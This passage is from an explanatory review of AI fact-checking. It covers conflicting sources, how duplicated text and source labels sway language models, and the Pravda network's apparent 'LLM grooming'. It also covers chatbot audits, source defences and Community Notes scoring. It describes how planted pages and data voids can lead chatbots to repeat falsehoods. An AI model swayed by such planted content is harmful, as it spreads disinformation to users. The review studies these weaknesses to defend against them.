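Only five questions required the model to reject a source as wrong, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions and partly, they suspect, because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. Checkers of viral posts will meet more false pages. Still, many apparent contradictions do not mean that a source is wrong. Search results for when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of different parts of the company. A count of 20 people driven out of Quay Street at midnight and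 a count of 60 the next morning could both be accurate.

The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, identified the right category for 65 percent of the questions. Models also handled the conflicts badly when writing answers. With an ordinary prompt, a reasoning version of the same model responded appropriately to 36 percent of the questions with conflicting opinions, but this rose to 88 percent when the prompt specified the kind of conflict. So the model could write a suitable answer but usually didn't recognise that one was needed.

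Newer models are good at the narrower task of noticing that documents conflict. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare a claim with each document separately and label the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. On 2,293 test cases, the model was correct 93 percent of the time. Separate comparisons cost more, but Liu and colleagues warn that models given all the documents in one prompt tend to merge or overlook contradictory details.

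### Which sources sway a language model

When a checker puts conflicting documents in one prompt, its answer depends on how the model weighs them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models released in 2024 or early 2025 do this. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, place or product, identical except for one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far the attribution shifted the model's answer.

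The models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which is worrying because popularity had little to do with accuracy in Google's test. In Marren County, the usual order would favour the county report and the newspaper, which gave the false statistic, over the triage worker. Schuster and colleagues do not recommend any fixed order, and they note that outside interests can capture an institution.

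Repeating a document reversed the order. The researchers put a government agency's table against a social media user's and tried three ways of strengthening the user's side:

| What the prompt contained on the social media side | Average shift in the models' answers | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two users | 34 points | Social media |
| Two copies of the table, from the same user | 30 points | Social media |
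| One copy of the table, with both users' names on it | 6 points | Government |

The second user made almost no difference. Seeing the same text twice swayed the models, even when it came from a single account. They would have been badly wrong in the opening example, because the five copies of an agency story repeat the same text.

Schuster and colleagues found that instructing models to judge the credibility of sources and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases didn't restore the original order. Training worked better. When Gemma-3-4B, a small model, was trained to give the same answer with and without the repetition and was also given a prompt about credibility, the effect of repetition fell by up to 79 percent. The bottom row of the table suggests a remedy that needs no training, which is to merge copies into one passage and list the outlets beside it. Schuster and colleagues caution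 that duplicates are harder to find in real collections than in their experiment, where they were identical.

Asking a model which source it considers more credible can't replace testing which source its answers follow. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the two methods gave opposite rankings. The test did not allow step-by-step reasoning, and the leading models of late 2026 may be harder to sway.

Adding trust scores barely improved accuracy in one test. Liu and colleagues told models which of their answers rested on conflicting documents and let them answer again, which raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, by one to four points. When they also had one model, gpt-oss-20b, rate how trustworthy each document was, its accuracy went from 85.03 to 85.19 percent. Without these ratings, their method treats all documents equally. In one failure, a model first answered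 correctly that Singapore's chewing gum law prohibits only importing and selling gum, but changed its answer after reading four official-looking pages with the claim that chewing gum was illegal too.

A checker can also take trust into account earlier, when it chooses which documents to read. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a fixed weight for its type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government documents, 0.75 for established news, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a test with ten queries on 120 health documents, the share of the top five results that were on topic rose from 48 to 72 percent.

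The share that came from ten deliberately misleading documents fell only from 32 to 28 percent, and it rose for two of the queries. That is a weak result for a method meant to keep out bad sources, especially since every misleading document was correctly labeled as AI-generated or a user's post. Someone planting false documents would presumably give them more trustworthy labels. Ten queries are also too few to support firm conclusions.

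The fixed weights can keep relevant evidence from the model, a problem the test didn't measure. Suppose the triage worker's post matches a query about scooter falls with a similarity of 0.9. Its score is 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. A government page with half the similarity scores 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.41 and ranks higher. With enough government pages about scooters, the post would never reach the model, even though it is the only document that casts doubt on the statistic.

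### Where the first trusted source comes from

Every method so far has a circular element. To rate a source, somebody has to know which of its claims are true, and to know that, they need sources they already trust. Dong and colleagues call this "a chicken-and-egg problem". Adding more ratings doesn't solve it. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) presents a program that predicts the reliability of news sites, using Lin and colleagues' merged score as ground truth. That score averages the opinions of experts, who formed them partly by reading other sources. If the experts share a bias, it passes into the score and then into the program's predictions.

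Truth discovery starts without any ratings, but it still assumes that sources are more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. If most independent sources share the same mistake, as they may with the chewing gum law, the program will label the mistake true and lower its ratings of the sources that got it right.

A checker can score sources on claims that get settled whether or not anyone trusts the sources, such as who won an election, whether a predicted strike happened, or how a court ruled. It can then use those scores to judge claims that remain open. Forethought proposes a tool that would collect a public figure's or organisation's past statements, sort them into facts, predictions and promises, and report a separate record for each. It estimates that covering one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. For controversial subjects, where even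 the settled claims are disputed, it suggests letting users choose which sources to trust.

Google's experiment offers some evidence that starting from settled facts helps. On a measure of how well it ranked true facts above false ones, the program scored 0.44 when it began with the same default accuracy for every site and 0.69 when it began with accuracies estimated from Freebase, a large public database of facts. Freebase also supplied most of the answer key, so the real gain may be smaller.

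A source's track record has to be long to be useful. If a source was right on 16 of 20 settled claims, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent, and its report could multiply the odds that a claim is true by anywhere from 1.4 to 11. With 80 right out of 100, the multiplier narrows to between 2.5 and 6.5. Few local reporters have 100 settled claims, and an anonymous forum poster usually has none. Records also transfer poorly between subjects, since a newspaper that never gets a football score wrong may still be careless with health statistics. Settled claims are also mostly easy ones, and a dishonest source can be accurate about everything except the subject it wants to mislead people about.

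A checker can sometimes use direct evidence instead of relying on another source. Dong and colleagues took the correct authors for their 100 test books from the covers, not from a more reliable bookstore. The equivalent evidence for the Quay Street fire is the burned building, and for the 40 percent figure it is the hospital's intake records from 2024.

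## What happens when someone plants false sources?

Truth discovery and outlet ratings work best when false claims come from honest mistakes. Some people publish false pages on purpose, and a checker that reads the open web can only judge claims by the pages its search returns.

Suppose a search tool returns the ten pages that best match a claim and can't tell honest pages from planted ones. If someone has published 50 false pages on a subject that 5,000 honest pages cover, a typical list of ten will contain none of the false ones. If only two honest pages exist, false pages will take at least eight of the ten places. Real search engines also favour sites with good reputations, but this doesn't help if no reputable site has covered the subject.

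A *data void* is a query for which few reliable pages exist. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, notes that chatbots do well on heavily reported events. When NewsGuard asked the leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, all except the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. Queries about Marren County are closer to a data void. If a scooter company planted pages blaming a kitchen stove for the Quay Street fire, one local news story might be the only page contradicting them.

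Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, tested the effect by publishing an invented ranking of technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. According to lilyraynyc's *The AI Slop Loop*, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews above its search results and ChatGPT all repeated the ranking within 24 hours, but Claude did not. Google replied that hardly anyone would search for this, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in data voids.

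### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of large-scale planting is a network of Russian sites called Pravda, which means "truth". It started in April 2022 and by early 2025 had about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. The sites only republish material, in dozens of languages, from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated their output at 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network probably exists to influence language models, a tactic it named "LLM grooming".

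NewsGuard, which sells its source ratings to AI companies and advertisers, tested whether the tactic works in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The testers asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network, using a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request worded as if from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 34 percent of their answers, refuted it in 48 percent and did neither in 18 percent. When asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened.

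Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this account. On April 22, 2025, they tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 prompts, entering each prompt four times per chatbot in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
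| Answers that repeated the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two tests differ much more on how often chatbots repeated the claims than on how often they cited the network. The prompts and the scoring explain part of this difference. A third of NewsGuard's prompts came from the user who wanted misinformation, and its analysts counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caution. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding scheme. NewsGuard's commercial interest in showing that chatbots need source ratings is a good reason to want those details, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

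Alyukov and colleagues argue that the citations came from data voids. Three of their prompts dealt with well-known claims that reputable outlets had debunked, and none of the 96 answers cited a Pravda site. Five prompts from NewsGuard's report led to 14 citations in 160 answers. Another five, about details found only in Pravda stories, led to 20 citations in 160 answers. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, so it must have linked to the network in roughly three out of ten of its answers. Only four of the 34 answers with links used them to support a false claim. However, a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

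Alyukov and colleagues conclude that ordinary users will rarely see this material, because it appears only when someone asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. This is probably right for ordinary use, but it is less reassuring for fact-checking, where the queries are specific by design and a new false claim has little reliable coverage at first. Data voids and manipulation are also compatible explanations, since planted pages have the most effect where there is little else to find. They note that someone may create a void artificially.

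Other counts also suggest that citations of the network are rare. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, found that popular models seldom link to Pravda sites. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) counted around 130 disinformation sources in answers about the war in Ukraine, and about three quarters of them had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. The four assistants in that test cited about 28,700 sources across all topics, most of them highly credible.

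A planted claim can also reach a checker through a more reputable source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda sites. A checker that relies on Wikipedia could therefore accept a claim from the network without opening any Pravda site.

### Newer tests of chatbots and search engines

NewsGuard's regular audits cover false news claims of any origin. As described earlier, the share of answers that repeated such claims nearly doubled in the year to August 2025, as refusals disappeared. NewsGuard (2025) also published a broader failure rate that counts refusals as failures, which fell from 49 to 35 percent. The share of answers repeating false claims is more relevant to a checker, because "not enough information" is sometimes the right verdict.

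The Decoder, a technology news site, lists false-answer rates from that audit of 10 percent for Claude, 17 for Gemini, 40 for ChatGPT, 47 for Perplexity and 57 for Inflection's chatbot. Perplexity had refuted every false claim a year earlier. The unrounded rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each chatbot probably answered only 30 prompts, and Claude's 10 percent would mean three false answers.

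NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR compared chatbots with search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The testers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. They also collected the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo show above their results.

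An answer counted as a "debunk" only if it opened by challenging the claim, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three quarters of the time on average, and the AI summaries did so more than half the time overall. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

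To compare chatbots and AI summaries with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot or summary failed if it did none of the three things, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed least often, search engines came next, and AI summaries failed most often.

NPR didn't test why, but its report contains some clues. Chatbots sometimes assessed where a claim came from. ChatGPT, for example, wrote that the numbers for a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots can find a debunking in another language and usually give a better answer when asked to look at the evidence again. Search summaries have to appear within moments, so they probably involve less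 searching and reasoning. The samples were also small. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on at most 14 answers.

The scoring may make the chatbots look slightly better than they are, because it counts only complete failures and leaves out muddled answers. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until its sixth paragraph. The scoring also helped the search engines, which needed only one good link on the page to pass, whether or not a reader would have clicked on it.

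Google objected that the questions were unlike normal searches and that many "failed" answers gave useful context. The first objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how often people see propaganda, but fact-checkers do ask questions like these.

Sources also seemed to affect the answers. State-aligned sites appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a narrative than in answers where it succeeded. This is consistent with bad pages causing bad answers, but a lack of reliable coverage of a question would also make both state-aligned sources and failed debunking more likely.

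Another NewsGuard audit from August 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found a similar figure. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24 percent of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53 percent of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer.

In September, NewsGuard examined sites that imitate local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of 168 answers to election questions, from seven chatbots, cited at least one such site with ties to a political network. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The audit shows that a checker could easily mistake a campaign's publication for a county newspaper. It doesn't show how many answers were wrong, because these sites may also publish accurate stories.

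### Machine-written pages

Language models make it cheap to fill a data void. At the costs Huang and colleagues measured, the 50 false pages in the example above would cost 75 cents to write.

*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) studied 84 websites in one influence campaign and found that 50 had accidentally published instructions to a language model, which is direct evidence that propagandists use these tools. One article contained a checklist with the item "Talk About Putin Positively" and notes on how the model had done so. These leaks don't show what share of the articles were machine-written, because a single leak was enough for a site to be counted and careful editing would remove the evidence.

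AI search tools already cite machine-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified about 16 percent of the distinct pages as AI-generated, with the highest share for environmental questions.

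The detector can make mistakes, and an AI-generated page isn't necessarily false or planted. A health department might use a model to draft accurate advice. But an AI-generated page may only restate other web pages, in which case it gives a checker no independent evidence.

### What defences have been shown to do

The strictest defence is to let a checker read only approved sources. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured the drawbacks of this restriction. They tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, ahead of a referendum on resuming membership talks. The service answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of about 670 articles written by experts and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs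 reviewed a large sample of the answers.

| | Expert archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that said the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Of those, reviews that called the answer publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, because reviewers could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant but archive articles only as out of date. The archive also dates from 2011 to 2013, so searching an up-to-date list of outlets would probably answer many more questions. Most complaints about web pages concerned partisan sites, opinion pieces and weak sourcing. The study therefore shows the drawbacks of restricting sources better than it shows how well a restriction protects against planted pages.

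It also shows that asking a model to prefer good sources does not restrict it to them. Adding a list of trusted sites to the prompt raised the share of citations from those sites from 12 to only 21 percent. To keep a checker within a list, a developer has to enforce the list in the search tool. Like source-aware reranking, such a restriction could exclude the triage worker's post.

Blocking known bad sites loses less coverage. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open language model whose training data excludes the Pravda network and other listed domains. But NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding domains, and that other sites publish the same claims. None of these tests measured how much a block list reduces errors.

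None of them tested a rule requiring independent confirmation either. Such a rule should have helped with the story about *Le Point*, for which Meta AI found no official source to confirm the claim. The rule would have to count the Pravda network's 150 sites as one source. Its main drawback would be more verdicts of "not enough information" on true local stories that only one newspaper has covered.

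Showing each source's owner and date would take little effort, and the audits suggest that chatbots rarely provide this information. DFRLab found that chatbots failed to mention the Pravda network's links to Russia even when they cited reports documenting those links. Whether such labels improve verdicts is still untested in this setting. A dishonest site can also give a false owner or date, so a checker would need ownership records from somewhere other than the site.

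Publishing reliable pages directly addresses the shortage of good sources. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more false answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers found that adding fact-checks to a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. For the Quay Street fire, a dated statement on the fire department's own site would give every checker something to find besides a planted story.

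## Whose verdict counts as the truth?

A checker's accuracy depends on whose verdicts it is scored against. If two professionals would rate a claim differently, a model that contradicts one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Two studies of how well fact-checkers agree seem to contradict each other. One of them, Lim (2018), *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. The two outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lim described this in the draft as much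 too low for social science.

In *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a site known for checking rumours. A program found 749 claims that both had checked, and the ratings differed for 228 of them. The researchers examined these by hand and, after allowing for minor differences in the ratings, found one real conflict. According to *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023), it arose from the word "anyone", which PolitiFact took to mean "any American".

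The results look much more alike side by side. The figures for Lim come from a summary of the draft in Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*.

| Study | Claims both outlets rated | Same rating | Same rating or only a minor difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | 77 | 49 (64%) | 71 (92%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 | 521 (70%) | 748 (99.9%) |

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from how strictly each study compared the labels. The outlets use different scales, so somebody has to decide which labels match. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) notes that one outlet's "Mostly False" can mean the same as another's "Partly True". When Crowley (2023), PolitiFact's copy chief, wrote an article about Lee and colleagues' study, a reader commented that ratings on two different scales can't be "identical".

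The remaining gap, between 92 and 99.9 percent, probably comes from the choice of claims. Candidates' statements are often partly true, while many viral rumours are simply false. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found no disagreement between the Post and PolitiFact on whether statements by Donald Trump were false or misleading, and only moderate agreement on how deceptive they were. But the Post was keeping a database of Trump's false and misleading claims, so statements it considered true would not have been in the comparison.

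Agreement is lower when professionals rate posts that nobody selected for being clearly false. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a study in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users of X had asked AI systems to verify. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time, and Grok agreed with them almost as often. Several editors usually review an outlet's rating before it is published, which may make it more consistent than one person's judgement.

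*NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI news reporting, gives the clearest account of why experts differ. Its experts' agreement on whether claims were factual was only 0.39 on a scale similar to kappa. Their written reasons showed that they mostly agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. Senior fact-checkers also reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60 percent of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

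### What a six-step scale can measure

Suppose the hospital in Marren County publishes its memo, and PolitiFact rates the claim that scooter injuries rose 40 percent. PolitiFact uses "half true" for statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details, and "mostly false" for those that contain an element of truth but ignore critical facts. An editor who gives most weight to the county's recorded counts of 500 and 700 injuries could choose "half true", while one who gives most weight to the real rise of about 9 percent could choose "mostly false". If PolitiFact chose the first and a model the second, a test that counts only exact matches would penalise the model as heavily as if it had answered "true".

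This limits how high even an excellent model can score. Say that every claim has two defensible labels, one slightly better than the other, and that each outlet independently picks the better one with probability a. Two outlets then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

For this to equal the 64 percent in Lim's comparison, a has to be about 0.76. A model that always picked the better label would then match PolitiFact on only 76 percent of claims. That figure is rough because many claims have only one defensible label and some have three. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 matched PolitiFact on 85 percent of claims, but the documents it was given contained PolitiFact's rulings.

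Giving partial credit for neighbouring labels, as VeriTaS does with squared error, reduces the problem. It would also help if benchmarks reported how well a second fact-checker does on the same claims. A model that scores 60 percent is far behind professionals who score 95 but nearly level with professionals who score 62.

### Arguments over who should decide

Verdicts from professional fact-checkers have advantages as a standard. Fact-checkers publish their evidence, so readers can dispute it. *Show Me the Work* (2025) is based on interviews with fact-checkers. One describes peer review and collective decisions as protection against bias, and another recalls redoing the checks on one story about seven times. When two outlets rate the same claim, they hardly ever reach opposite conclusions.

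Critics object more to which claims fact-checkers choose than to their individual verdicts. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey that found about 70 percent of Republicans in the United States expected fact-checkers to favour one side. In 2018, the political news site RealClearPolitics began reviewing the work of six American fact-checkers. Kalev Leetaru, who launched the project, told Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, that one inspiration was Silicon Valley's reliance on fact-checkers as "third-party arbiters of truth". Facebook was then limiting the reach of posts that fact-checkers had debunked, so their choice of claims affected how widely posts spread.

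A biased selection of statements to check can mislead even if every verdict is correct. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 checkable statements, of which 100 are false. A fact-checker examines 60 false and 20 true statements from Party A, and 20 false and 20 true ones from Party B. The record will show 75 percent of Party A's checked statements as false and 50 percent of Party B's, although both parties make false statements at the same rate. Selection bias also affects tests of models. DeVerna and colleagues told each model who had made the claim, so a model could raise its score by learning how PolitiFact had usually rated that speaker.

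The arithmetic doesn't show that real fact-checkers select this way. Lopsided ratings could also mean that one party says more false things, and nobody can tell the two explanations apart without a random sample of statements. Fact-checkers don't draw one, because they look for statements worth a reader's time. In *RJI Student Innovation Fellow finds fact checking trickier than anticipated*, Haas describes learning to choose claims at PolitiFact as harder than picking a quotation from a Sunday talk show.

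Outlets also differ in how often they confirm a claim. Wack and Warren cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of Snopes's gave a verdict of "true" or "mostly true."

Some fact-checkers don't use labels. Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy write verdicts of a sentence or more, which, according to *Show Me the Work*, can specify which parts of a claim are true. Poynter (2017) lists drawbacks of ratings, including that readers may notice only the rating and that editors' standards may shift over the years. Bill Adair, who created PolitiFact's scale, conceded that ratings aren't perfect but defended them overall. Written verdicts are harder to use for scoring a model, because somebody has to judge whether the model's verdict means the same as the fact-checker's.

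Another approach is to let users decide. Meta's page about its *Community Notes* programme says that the company doesn't want to be an arbiter of truth and relies on its users instead of outside fact-checking organisations. Meta took the idea and the algorithm from X.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, on what was then Twitter. Contributors need a verified phone number, six months of activity and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). They write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note under the post only if its ratings pass a test. At first, 84 percent of the ratings had to be favourable, so an organised group could get a note shown by voting together.

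Wojcik and colleagues replaced this rule with a model that predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more lenient this rater is than others. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The *note intercept*, i_n, is the support that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain. The program estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without any labels for the sides, and the scale it finds closely follows left-right politics.

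An invented example shows what the intercept measures. In it, left-leaning raters have a factor of −1, right-leaning raters have a factor of +1, μ is 0.3, and every rater is equally lenient.

| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Share of all ratings | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Note B | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0.6 | 0 |

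For Note A, the model has to predict 1 for left-leaning raters and 0 for right-leaning raters, so 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0. Adding the equations gives i_n = 0.2, and f_n is then −0.5. The larger number of left-leaning raters doesn't affect these values. For Note B, both groups average 0.9, which gives i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0. The old rule would have published both notes. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) lists the current thresholds as an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, so only Note B can appear.

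If only the left had rated Note A, the single equation i_n − f_n = 0.7 would have many solutions. The program therefore adds a penalty for large numbers to its prediction errors, with a weight of 0.15 for the intercepts and 0.03 for the factors. Because intercepts are penalized five times as heavily, the solution with the smallest penalty puts five sixths of the 0.7 into the factor and leaves an intercept of only 0.12. A note can therefore get a high intercept only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful.

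The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that a note with k ratings has an intercept of about

i_n = s × k / (k + 9),

where s is the average support left over after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. Note B, with s = 0.6, needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. An extra "helpful" rating can even hurt. If a lenient rater was predicted to give 0.7 and gives 1, the surplus is 0.3, which pulls a note that has barely passed back below 0.40.

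### Speed, coverage and borrowed work

Laprevotte reports that 9 percent of proposed notes on X appear publicly, on average 26 hours after the post, by which time most misleading posts have already had most of their views. Meta's rate is 6 percent. Professional fact-checkers are slower still. During the 2022 American midterm elections, the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared.

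Many good notes fail only because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every main condition except the intercept. About a third would pass if they received enough further ratings that were equally favourable. Among the older notes in this group, 44 percent received no ratings after the first day.

Coverage is low even for posts that people doubt. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Contributors had proposed notes on 15.6 percent of them, and X had displayed one on 3.3 percent. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming that a questioned post was accurate, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear. A benchmark can therefore get misleading posts from displayed notes, but not verified ones. The lack of a note, like the lack of a published fact-check, is almost no evidence that a post is true.

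de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, an analysis of a year of X's data for ISD, conclude that the features that make the system credible also make it slow and weak on polarising topics. It is also open to manipulation. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes, and a study showing that accounts could fake agreement across party lines. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that once the model has allowed for viewpoint, it gives every rater equal influence over a note's quality score, however reliable that rater has been.

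The crowd relies partly on professional fact-checkers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies. One found that notes on misleading claims that others had already documented were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sites as other sources. The other found that notes are faster than professional checks but tend to build on them when a false story is common. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers because notes have replaced them, the notes will have fewer checks to cite.

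### Notes written by AI

X has let outside programs propose Community Notes since September 2025, but people still rate them. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that in June 2026 their own AI writer produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those that raters approved for display, while its notes took up only 22 percent of all ratings. The daily number of displayed notes has risen by 86 percent since AI writers joined.

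Some of this efficiency comes from avoiding difficult posts. One model predicts which posts are likely to get an approved note, and passes only 17 percent of posts in the largest feed to the writing models. Another model deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three ratings. The team also trained one of the writing models on what raters had found helpful. These steps make good use of volunteers' time, but they steer the system toward notes that will win approval, and raters may not approve a true note on a bitterly disputed subject.

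In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. The AI writer used Grok-4-fast to search and GPT-5-mini to write, both 2025 models. The last three rows show how often raters chose certain tags. Raters could choose the last two tags only if they hadn't rated the note fully helpful.

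| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Notes displayed | 13% | 18% |
| Average score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| "Good sources" | 58% | 51% |
| "Incorrect" | 24% | 23% |
| "Note not needed" | 37% | 26% |

X displayed fewer of the AI notes, but they usually arrived later because AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. Late notes get fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. People who rated every note on a post slightly preferred the AI notes, and AI notes got better ratings on average from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. Raters favored their sourcing and neutral wording. Critical raters marked AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often, and the small difference could be due to chance. The AI also tried to correct jokes and opinions, which explains many of the "not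 needed" tags.

X has also tried having an AI draft notes and revise them in response to raters' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that feedback improved the drafts, but only 1.8 percent of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human ones. The median draft had five raters, and most people who rated a first version didn't return to rate the second.

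Language models now write more than half of displayed notes, so a checker scored against those notes could do well by sharing the models' sources and blind spots. Human raters approved the notes, but they may not have opened the links.

### What agreement across viewpoints shows

Notes that pass the test are often accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found that 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Both subjects have a large scientific literature, so the figure may not hold for notes on local news or political statistics.

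Requiring approval from both sides mainly removes errors that appeal to only one of them, but it also removes accurate notes that one side dislikes. Note A in the example could be true, since its low intercept shows only that the right-leaning raters rejected it. Raters also judge whether a note is helpful, so an accurate note can fail because it is badly worded or they think the post doesn't need one.

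Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users to test the notes that their model chose. People who saw a note were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the post it corrected. This shows that the notes persuade readers across party lines, but false notes could do the same, so the survey can't show that the notes are true.

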